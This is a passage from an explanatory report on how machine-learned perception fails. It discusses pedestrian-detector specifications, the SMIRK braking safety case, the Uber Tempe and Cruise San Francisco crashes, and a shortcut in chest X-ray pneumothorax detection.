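| A specification, but uninterpretable software | 0.26 | 0.97 |

A neural pedestrian detector usually has neither a complete specification nor interpretable internals. The table doesn't include this combination, but its figures give a range for the combined loss, provided the two problems don't make each other worse. By weight, a missing specification rules out 48% of the testing methods and uninterpretable software rules out 3%, so together they rule out 48% to 51%, leaving about half. For verification, at most 26% remain, and possibly none.

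These scores come from yes-or-no judgements by two researchers, and they count methods without regard to how many faults each one finds. They also don't capture the standard's stricter expectation that developers must carefully assess every failed test, because they can in principle remove any software error on a known input. A detector that misses 5% of 10,000 people in a test set produces 500 such failures, and retraining it to fix some may cause others.

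### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki's remedy is to write down as much as possible. A *partial specification* is a constraint that every correct pair of input and output must satisfy, although it needn't fix the output for every input. For a function F that answers "yes" or "no" to an image I, they give these examples:

- Sufficient condition: if an object has two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected, and is standing, then F(I) = yes. Someone in a wheelchair is a pedestrian without meeting this condition.
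- Necessary condition: if F(I) = yes, then the object is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall. Plenty of shorter objects aren't pedestrians.
- Invariance: F(g(I)) = F(I), where g moves the content of the image one pixel to the right.

For a detector that also draws a box, the last constraint becomes an *equivariance*: when the image moves, the box should move with it.

Engineers can use such constraints throughout development. They can create extra training images by shifting existing ones, choose a network designed to tolerate shifts, and penalise violations during training. In a moving car, a monitor can reject a "pedestrian" that is 10 feet tall.

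The two authors concede that even these simple constraints hold only with high likelihood. A shop mannequin or a performer on stilts could be an exception. The invariance can't hold for every image either, because enough one-pixel moves would take the pedestrian out of the picture, and the answer should then change. It needs a precondition, such as the whole person staying in view.

A true constraint can also rule out very little. For example, a detector that always outputs "no pedestrian" satisfies both the invariance and the necessary condition. Only the sufficient condition rules it out, and that condition is the hardest of the three to check.

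Salay and Czarnecki call this difficulty the grounding problem. One can write the sufficient condition in formal logic, with symbols for "leg", "arm", "torso" and "head", but a program that checks it has to find legs in an array of pixels. Nobody has a complete definition of a leg, so the formula has the same problem as the dictionary definitions of "pedestrian".

In reply, they choose a specification language closer to images. A wire-frame figure with movable joints captures what people mean by a standing body, and software can try to fit it to a picture. Deformable part models, an older kind of pedestrian detector, work roughly like this. Such a model still learns partly from examples, as they admit, but they count it as a specification because a person can inspect it and see roughly what it includes.

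This answers only part of the objection. If the model has learned from people in trousers, it may miss the legs of someone in a long skirt, so its concept of a leg can also differ from the intended one. But an engineer can look at the wire frame and notice that it can't represent a person in a wheelchair, which is much harder to notice in millions of network parameters. The objection also doesn't apply equally to all constraints. A shift is an operation on pixels, and a laser scanner can measure height, so neither requires a definition of a leg.

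### Letting people set the limits

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) relies on people's ability to recognise an object instead of defining it. The system's answers shouldn't change when an image is altered in a way that doesn't change people's answers.

To make this testable, they need a measure of how much an image has changed. They use

Δ = 1 − VIF

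where VIF is an existing measure of how much visual information survives the change. They set Δ to 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image. They then showed about 2,000 people original and altered images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. The alterations included frost, blur, noise and changes of brightness. For each one, they estimated the value of Δ at which people's performance dropped significantly.

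People stayed accurate on images with added frost up to Δ = 0.84, but with random colour change only up to 0.48. Up to each limit, the system must be at least as accurate on altered images as on the originals. A second requirement compares the system's answers before and after the change, so engineers can check it on unlabelled images.

ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, did not satisfy either requirement for random noise. Its accuracy fell by an estimated 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61 points, so the drop could be chance. The model failed because the test requires 95% confidence that accuracy hasn't dropped at all. Requiring evidence that a system is reliable before it passes is sensible for safety, but this result is weak evidence that noise harms the model more than people.

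A system can also pass while being wrong most of the time. Hu and colleagues explain the accuracy requirement with an example of a model that passes because it recognises one original image in three and one altered image in three. A pedestrian detector that ignores wheelchair users in clear weather could likewise pass if it also ignored them in frost. The method can therefore expose an implementation gap, but it won't reveal that the labels omit wheelchair users. Its limits also apply only to one task and one kind of image, so the experiment would need repeating with pedestrians in street scenes.

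### SMIRK, a complete safety case

A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Companies rarely publish theirs. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues built an emergency braking system for a simulated car and published the whole case. They followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York whose six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method requires 34 documents or other pieces of evidence.

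SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The engineers identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. They rated missing a pedestrian as more severe but ghost braking as harder to control, because a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but can do nothing about sudden unwanted braking.

When the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An anomaly detector then checks whether the object resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the part of the image containing the object, and rejects the object if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. Finally, the system applies simple rules, for example that a pedestrian must be on the ground.

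The engineers severely restricted SMIRK's operational design domain to rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The simulator's catalogue has eight pedestrians: six adults in ordinary or business clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The non-pedestrian objects are a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder.

In this world the specification problem nearly disappears, because "pedestrian" has a complete list of members. The data requirements can then be exact. The images must show pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres, for example, and a box may be at most 10% larger than the smallest one that fits. The network learned from three of the adults and the cylinder. Engineers from another company, who had no part in training it, verified it on a woman, the boy, the road worker, the cube and the pyramid.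 These are the main results:

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified, within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% (as written) | 0.13% | 2.3% |

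Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement, but the 2.3% on the last row exceeds the written limit. The requirement is that 99% of the sequences contain no more than one miss, which allows 1% to fail. The results table instead applies a limit of 3%. Two formal inspections, independent verification and peer review did not remove the mismatch.

The anomaly detector, which was meant to keep boxes and cones from counting as pedestrians, solved the problem of false positives but added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. The published breakdown lists 2,546 of these (92%) under "males", and the only man in this part of the data is the road worker. His work clothes presumably looked unlike anything the three training figures wore. The car did brake in all four system tests with him, but the overall miss rate of 3.2% doesn't show that most of the added misses were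 images of one person.

Even the meaning of an error took the team some time to agree on. They count a detection as correct only if the predicted box and the true box overlap enough:

overlap = shared area / combined area ≥ 0.5

If the network finds a distant child but draws the box badly, the detection counts as a false positive. About half of the network's 330 false positives within 80 metres were children, for whom braking would have been right. The measure for the first row also divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%.

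In the system tests, SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and never braked for a shape in the other 13. It still hit two pedestrians who started close to the car, one of them at almost full speed. These runs count as passes because the test requires only that the car start braking.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated scenes contain only what their scripts put there, so the network has had little exposure to anything but pedestrians. All the pedestrians share one radar signature. They expect the requirements to carry over to a real car, but say that the work on data and deployment would change most, and they warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

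### From error rates to crashes

SMIRK's team took the 93% figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and confirmed in testing that the system worked with it. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of crashes. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) try to derive perception requirements that way. They look for *hazardous misperception patterns*, each of which pairs a driving situation with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, a car waiting to turn left may miss an oncoming vehicle for long enough to pull out in front of it.

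The permitted crash rate then limits how often each pattern may occur. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a situation arises once every 100 km, the errors occur in one such situation in a million, and half of those cases end in a crash. This pattern would cause one crash per 200 million km. An error far from the car may have no effect on the crash rate, and ten scattered misses may matter less than ten in a row.

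*Perception contracts* start from the controller and ask how wrong its input can be before the car becomes unsafe. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract M as a function that assigns a set of permitted outputs to every true state of the car and its surroundings. It has to satisfy two conditions within a chosen set of safe states:

- Conformance: whatever the weather or light, the perception system's output is in M(x) when the true state is x.
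- Correctness: if the controller receives any output in M(x), the car's next state is still safe.

Suppose a car needs 25 metres to stop and brakes when it estimates that the vehicle ahead is 30 metres away. The contract can permit estimates that are up to 5 metres too high, because the car would still have room to stop.

While driving, the car can't observe the true state directly, so Miao and colleagues work backwards from the perception system's output to all the states that could have produced it, and have the controller act on the riskiest. They learned this backward step from about 5,000 examples and tested it in a simulator on lane-keeping and following another car. All 54 scenarios were safe with perfect perception, but 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure with real detectors, all of them in fog or rain. Acting on the riskiest state made 33 of the 45 safe (73%) and lengthened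 trips by only 2.8% on average.

Miao and colleagues prove that the car stays safe as long as the true state lies within the predicted set, a condition called conformance that testing can support but not prove. On new data, conformance held only 91.2% of the time, and they trace all 12 remaining failures to lapses in conformance.

Their experiments involved no pedestrians, and a contract for pedestrians would also need a definition of who counts as one. The distance to a car ahead is a physical quantity with a true value, but "There is a pedestrian 20 metres ahead" is true or false only under such a definition. *The missing link* relies on the same definition because it defines a misperception by comparing the system's output with the correct answer. Engineers can use either method to work out how many errors are tolerable, but not to decide whether failing to report a wheelchair user is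 an error.

### Detecting any obstacle

Salay and Czarnecki propose that developers first ask whether a safety requirement needs machine learning at all. They consider "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" impossible to specify completely, but think engineers could specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" precisely and program it using radar and laser scanners. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a system that detects all obstacles also detects all pedestrians, including those the annotation rules omit. A car that brakes for every obstacle could therefore do without a definition of "pedestrian".

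This is the best available fallback, and it makes sense to run it alongside a trained detector. But a drifting plastic bag is also an obstacle in some sense, and so is a cloud of exhaust to some sensors. A car that brakes hard for these creates the ghost-braking hazard that the SMIRK team rated as almost uncontrollable for the driver. If engineers filter out harmless obstacles, they have to define "harmless", which brings back part of the original problem.

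The fallback also works better for things already in the car's path than for things about to enter it. A car can pass a litter bin on the kerb at normal speed, but it should slow down for a child standing in the same place. Salay and Czarnecki note that a car that has identified an object as a pedestrian can allow for unpredictable movement. As an intermediate rule, they suggest that the car treat any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian when the detector has low confidence. This rule doesn't help when the detector is wrong but has high confidence.

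### Do newer standards fill the hole?

Much of this criticism concerns ISO 26262, and the industry has since written other standards, including ISO 21448. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance on safety requirements, data and the safety argument for AI components in road vehicles. It is a "publicly available specification", a type of document that can precede a full standard.

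These documents fill a gap because a developer who follows them has to write down requirements for the data, explain why those requirements suffice and show the evidence to an assessor. Written requirements make it easier for the assessor to ask why a dataset contains no wheelchair users.

Standards don't supply the missing definition, and a general standard could hardly do so, because the right definition depends on what the car does with it. Borg and colleagues found that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level demands and leave each organisation to decide what evidence to collect and whether it is enough. *Risk Management Core* noted that ISO 21448 also doesn't refer to any method for finding faults in the specification itself. The SMIRK team still had to use a lot of judgement, even though it followed a detailed method in a world with only eight pedestrians.

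### Driving without a pedestrian class

In *end-to-end* driving, a network learns to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking, usually from recordings of human drivers. Nobody has to label pedestrians in the training data, and the finished system doesn't need a component that detects them. Salay and Czarnecki leave such systems out of their analysis, which assumes separate components with defined functions.

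If human drivers brake for wheelchair users, a network that learns from those drivers gets the right example even though no annotation rule mentions wheelchairs. Learning from drivers therefore removes one source of the specification gap.

Wheelchair users are as rare in driving recordings as in labelled images, and a network can learn a shortcut from either. The makers still intend the car to stop for certain people and not for a drifting bag, so a tester has to specify which objects it should stop for before judging whether it has failed. This moves the definition of "pedestrian" from the training labels into the test. Testing on a track with only one adult dummy in a black shirt amounts to a narrower definition than most annotation rules give.

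Engineers also can't measure a miss rate within 50 metres, or reject a detection of a 10-foot pedestrian, if the system doesn't output its detections. Some developers have their end-to-end networks output detected objects as well, so engineers can run these checks but must again define the objects.

A partial specification is still useful because it can constrain the car's behaviour directly. If a simulated car stops for a woman walking across the road, engineers can put her in a wheelchair or a reflective jacket, keep her position and speed the same, and require the car to stop again. They still have to think of each variation to test.

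## Two crashes in which a person was sensed but not treated as one

Once a driving system labels an object, other software predicts where it will go and decides whether to brake. Errors in that software can lead to injury even when the label is right, and the software can sometimes compensate for a wrong label. Investigators have described two crashes in enough detail to separate these steps. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In San Francisco in October 2023, another vehicle threw a woman into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, then dragged her along the road.

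### How Uber's software predicted movement

The car in Tempe was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, including a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and cameras. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the system turned detections into predictions.

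The system classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then predicted the object's path from a goal associated with its class and from its *tracking history*, the positions where the sensors had already detected it. For example, the system usually assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of moving along that lane.

Using a class this way is reasonable, because a single scan shows where an object is but not where it is going, and most cars in a lane follow that lane. But if the system misclassifies an object, it also assigns that object the wrong goal.

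Uber's design added to this risk. Whenever the class of an object changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. To measure a speed, software needs at least two positions and the time between them:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Just after an object's class changed, the system had only one usable position for it, so it generally predicted that the object would stay where it was. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule. Perhaps the designers took a change of class as a sign that the sensors had found a different object.

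The system assigned no goal to objects it classified as "other". It treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still extend such a person's measured movement to predict that they would cross, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian from one moment to the next.

### The last 5.6 seconds

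At 9:58 pm on 18 March, the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) in the right-hand lane of a lit road. Herzberg was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk. Radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The timeline below follows the crash report and the NTSB's more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Path predicted |
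|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (by radar) | none; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other (by lidar, like all later classes) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | several changes between vehicle and other | stationary after each change, otherwise along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
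| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and fully in its path |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and fully in its path |

Herzberg was about 10 feet from the kerb of the median when the radar detected her, and the middle of the car's lane was about 40 feet from that kerb. She covered the roughly 30 feet between them in 5.6 seconds, or 5.4 feet (1.6 metres) a second. A program that had kept her past positions and extended them in a straight line should have predicted, about four seconds before the crash, that she would be in the car's lane, however it classified her.

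The lost history explains only part of the error. Between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before the impact, the classification stayed "bicycle" and Herzberg moved about five feet sideways, yet the system kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal it assigned to a bicycle than to the movement the lidar had measured.

At 1.5 seconds the class changed to "other", and the system planned to steer right, around what it classed as a stationary object. Herzberg was walking from left to right, into the car's planned path. By 1.2 seconds the plan no longer worked, and the system detected an emergency.

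The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. In one passage the NTSB attributes this to her being away from a crosswalk, because the design made no allowance for jaywalkers. But elsewhere it states that the system could identify pedestrians and only failed to assign them the goal of crossing in such places. That failure can explain why the system predicted her path wrongly, but it doesn't obviously explain why it misclassified her. The bicycle beside her may have caused the misclassification, though the investigators don't establish this.

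### Braking, the operator and the company

Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², about 0.7 g, and the rate at which it could build up at 5 m/s³. Reaching full permitted braking therefore took 7 / 5 = 1.4 seconds. Within these limits, a car doing 44 mph needs about 41 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds at that speed. The system detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, nearly a second too late to stop.

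When preventing a crash would take harder braking than the limits allowed, the system held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It relied on the operator to step in during that second but did not warn her. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would make its cars brake violently when they didn't need to. After the second passed, the system would brake as hard as it was allowed to only if this could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

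Braking at once, within Uber's limits, would have slowed the car by about ½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 m/s, or 8 mph, before impact. The car actually slowed by about 4 mph and hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The one-second delay therefore added less to the impact speed than the late prediction and the weak braking that Uber allowed.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could stop harder, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated its system's response to 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the impact, and the car avoided her in 17 variations and slowed to under 10 mph before hitting her in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the results are probably too good. Thatcham Research ran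 a track test in Britain with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard car also either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

The NTSB names the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

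The NTSB also blames Uber's safety culture. The company had no safety division or dedicated safety manager, and in autumn 2017 it cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Its cameras recorded operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the video. People are bad at monitoring automated systems, especially ones that seldom fail, so a lone operator needed more support than Uber gave her. The agency also lists as factors Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and insufficient oversight of testing by Arizona's transport department.

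### Would a better detector have saved Herzberg?

"Vehicle" is the wrong label for a woman pushing a bicycle under any sensible annotation rules, and "other" is not much better, so the classifier had an implementation gap. But "bicycle" may have been correct under Uber's rules if labellers were told to draw one box around a bicycle and the person beside it. In that case, the fault would lie in the specification. The investigation did not establish which rules the labellers followed.

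The missing jaywalking goal is a clearer specification gap, although it concerns how pedestrians behave rather than who counts as a pedestrian. Uber knew that people crossed outside crosswalks. It trained its operators to expect jaywalkers, and the operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had also driven the same route about 50,000 times. The company relied on the operator, rather than the software, to handle jaywalkers.

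The most serious of the three faults was how the system used its labels. An object was moving across the road towards the car's lane, and a car should slow down for that whether the object is a pedestrian, a cyclist or a vehicle. Uber's software could not detect the movement because it discarded the object's earlier positions each time it changed the object's class, and because it gave too much weight to the goals.

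A better detector might still have prevented the crash by itself. If the system had continuously classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 5.2 seconds onwards, it could have extended her measured movement and had time to brake. But the detector would have had to be very consistent. Suppose a classifier assigns the right class in 95% of scans, runs ten times a second, and makes its errors independently. Its chance of making no errors in three seconds would be only 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. Each error would erase the movement history, so a detector with high accuracy could still fail as the one in Tempe did.

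In this design, scattered errors damaged the history more than a long run of the same error would have. But a consistent wrong label wouldn't necessarily have saved Herzberg, as the one second in which the system kept labeling her a "bicycle" shows. Ordinary accuracy figures would not show these problems, because they measure how often labels are wrong, not what the next piece of software does with them.

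### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test there a week later. When Uber resumed in December 2018, it confined its cars to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh with a limit of 25 mph.

By then it had changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed and to treat crossing as a possible goal for a pedestrian anywhere. It had also removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of an impact, and raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, from 5 to 20 m/s³. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on. Each car carried two employees, and if the one in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, a camera system alerted that person and a supervisor.

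Uber then ran sensor data from the crash through a version of the software from September 2018. The company reported that this version would have avoided the crash, classifying Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and starting to brake more than 4 seconds before it. The classifier and the prediction rules had both changed, so the test can't show whether either change alone would have been enough. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms without the delay, but it had tested this only at speeds up to 25 mph, where late braking is less dangerous.

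The NTSB's report ends with recommendations; the agency does not determine liability. The NTSB asked the federal regulator NHTSA to require a safety self-assessment from every company testing automated vehicles on public roads, and asked Arizona to require companies to apply before testing. It also recommended that Uber finish setting up a formal system for managing safety, which the company expected to take four to five years.

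### Hit twice in San Francisco

The technical account of the Cruise crash comes from Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise hired. Cruise published it with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two into one timeline. Parts of the technical analysis are redacted, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both documents present Cruise as favorably as possible. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report doesn't cover General Motors' internal discussions.

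On the night of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way.

| Seconds from impact | What the system registered or concluded | What the Cruise car did |
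|---|---|---|
| −7.7 | a pedestrian who will cross the car's lane | kept accelerating |
| −4.8 | paths of the woman and the Nissan that could meet; no check for a collision between them | kept accelerating |
| −2.9 | a camera image of the Nissan hitting her | held its speed at about 18 mph |
| −2.0 | continuous tracking of her ended | held its speed |
| −0.78 | she entered the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead | sped up slightly |
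| −0.3 | last correct classification as a pedestrian | no braking yet |
| −0.25 | occupied space ahead | sent commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | a side impact | hit her with its front bumper at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | no person under the car | stopped |
| 1.83 | no person under the car | began to pull over, dragging her |
| 5.8 | abnormal wheel slip | began to slow down |
| 8.8 | no person under the car | stopped for good |

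The system had been tracking the woman for more than half a minute. It correctly predicted that she would leave the car's lane before the car arrived, so the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. This left it less time to react when something unusual happened. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other steps to protect the person.

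Accounts differ on whether the car could have avoided her. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent concluded that the car could not have predicted the accident. Koopman replies that the system had calculated two paths that could meet, and had a view of the Nissan hitting her almost three seconds before the second impact. A driver can reasonably be expected to slow down after seeing someone get hit in the next lane, even if foreseeing exactly where the person will land is a lot to ask. Exponent itself lists the failure to anticipate that she might re-enter the lane as a contributing factor.

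Exponent found that even if the car had not anticipated her movement, it could have stopped in time by braking as soon as she entered its lane. This is plausible because stopping from 18.4 mph in 21.5 feet takes an average deceleration of about 0.53 g, or somewhat more allowing for the delay in the brakes. The car instead sent its braking command half a second later, and braked hard only after it had hit her.

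The Cruise car braked because something was in the road ahead and its software treated any unidentified obstacle as a possible person. Uber's software had treated unknown objects as stationary and mostly irrelevant. Cruise's general obstacle detection was the safer design, but it triggered the braking too late to prevent the impact.

### "Side impact"

After a collision, the car would either stay where it was or pull over out of traffic, depending partly on how its software classified the collision. Engineers call the final stopped state a "minimal risk condition", although stopping there doesn't guarantee the lowest possible risk.

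The lidar had a poor view of the woman in the last moments because the car's body blocked the beams. According to an excerpt from Exponent's analysis published in The Autopian, these sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent up and out towards the next lane. With so few consistent detections, the collision software placed her beside the car and classified the frontal collision as a side impact. An error about the car's position also contributed to the decision to pull over, although the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

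The car stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then dragged her some 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. A camera on its left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The system briefly detected the legs but neither classified nor tracked them. Her body obstructed a wheel, which began to spin, and the software treated this as a fault in the car's movement and stopped the car, without ever identifying a person underneath. Otherwise, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

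Exponent found no broken hardware and no malfunctioning software. The crash is therefore the kind of harm that ISO 21448 covers.

Koopman reports that the software that predicted the woman's path was machine-learned, but he doesn't say whether Cruise's engineers trained or programmed the part that classified collisions. Fixing a learned classifier might require images of people partly under a car, while fixing a programmed one might require a different rule for missing data. Either way, this was an implementation gap in the concept of a side impact, because "side impact" has a clear meaning that excludes a collision with the front bumper.

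"Pedestrian" also had an implementation gap. The specification played no evident part, since any sensible definition still covers a person after a car hits them. People sprawled across a bonnet are presumably very rare in training images, which may be why the system lost track of her.

The dragging resulted mainly from how the software used these labels. Just before the impact, the car treated the object ahead as a possible person. Two seconds later, the software allowed it to drive on without having determined where that object had gone. Exponent concedes that an alert human driver would have known there had been an impact and stopped to investigate.

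A better detector could have helped with both injuries. If it had kept tracking the woman as she fell into the lane, the car might have braked in time, and if it had recognised her legs in the side camera's images, the car might have stayed still. A better network using only lidar would have helped much less, because hardly any of her body was in the lidar's view.

Cruise could have prevented the dragging with its existing detector by making the car stay put after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human had looked. Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear that it had hit someone, but it was already pulling over. Remote staff make mistakes too, as the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin showed, and a stationary car can block traffic, but a short wait would have done very little harm here. Cruise's cars had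 drawn a lot of criticism for blocking traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design.

### Permits, recall and disclosure

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, partly over the car's behaviour and partly because, it said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators that day. The law firm found that Cruise had meant to rely on a full video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection probably disrupted playback in three meetings, and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

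Cruise paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, estimating that all of them had the defect. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists the affected component as the "Collision Detection Subsystem". Cruise said the defect could make a car pull over after certain collisions when it should have stayed still, so the recall addressed the second injury, not the first. By then NHTSA was investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

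Cruise's chief executive resigned, the company dismissed nine executives, and in December it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating the company in January 2024.

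## Collapsed lungs on chest X-rays

A *pneumothorax* is air between the lung and the chest wall, where it can make the lung collapse. It may follow an injury or a medical procedure, or occur spontaneously. *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology* warns that some forms lead to respiratory failure without treatment. The usual treatment is a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out.

X-rays often wait in a long queue before a radiologist reads them. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays* (Taylor, Mielke and Mongan, 2018) proposed software that would help radiologists read those showing a pneumothorax first. A patient with a chest drain gains little from this, because a doctor has usually found the problem already. The intended concept is therefore an untreated pneumothorax. It belongs to the fourth level of abstraction, since it depends on what doctors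 have done as well as on where the air is.

### Labels from radiologists' reports

Training a network takes thousands of labelled X-rays, and paying radiologists to label them is expensive. *ChestX-ray8* (2017), a dataset from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), avoided this cost by using software to extract labels from reports that radiologists had already written. The dataset contains 108,948 X-rays of 32,717 patients, with labels for eight conditions. An enlarged version, ChestX-ray14, has 112,120 X-rays and 14 conditions. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports that the software analysed the grammar of each sentence and applied handwritten rules to find statements that a condition was present.

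*PadChest* (Bustos, 2019) describes a Spanish dataset of more than 160,000 X-rays. Physicians labelled 27% of its reports and a neural network labelled the rest, scoring 0.93 out of 1 on a separate test set. The score measures how well the network labelled the reports, not how well a report indicates who needs help.

After inserting a drain, doctors take more X-rays to check that the lung is expanding. If some air remains, the radiologist mentions it, and the software correctly labels the image as positive. One treated patient can contribute several positive images taken after the drain was inserted, but often only one from before.

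| Concept | What belongs to it | How it differs from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | an untreated pneumothorax | |
| Specified | a pneumothorax mentioned in the report | adds treated cases; omits those the radiologist missed |
| Implemented, if the network relies entirely on drains | a visible chest drain | adds drained patients with no air left; omits untreated cases |

Emergency departments often miss a pneumothorax, particularly when its signs are subtle, as Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) note in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*. A network trained on reports that miss these cases learns to classify the X-rays as normal.

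### The chest-drain result

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the effect of drains on a real network. *Hidden stratification* means that one label covers several groups of cases that nobody has labelled separately, so a good average score can hide poor performance on one of them.

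The researchers used DenseNet-121, a common 121-layer image network, which John Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked which pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain.

The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The researchers also reported the share of the network's positive answers that were correct.

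| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Positive answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | not given |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 60% |

Of the pneumothorax cases, 80% had a chest drain, so these easier cases dominated the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network finds 76 of 80 cases with a drain and 12 of 20 without one. Its sensitivity on the test set would be 88%, but in an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, it would find only 60% of cases.

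When the network misses an untreated pneumothorax, it is wrong by both the labels and the intended concept, so the error belongs to the implementation gap. The specification gap helped cause the error, because the labels included treated patients, whose chest drains the network could use as a shortcut.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.77 may overstate how much the network relies on the shortcut. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal by itself, so the cases without a drain probably include more small ones, which are harder to see. A better test would also include drained patients with no pneumothorax and count how often the network wrongly labels them positive.

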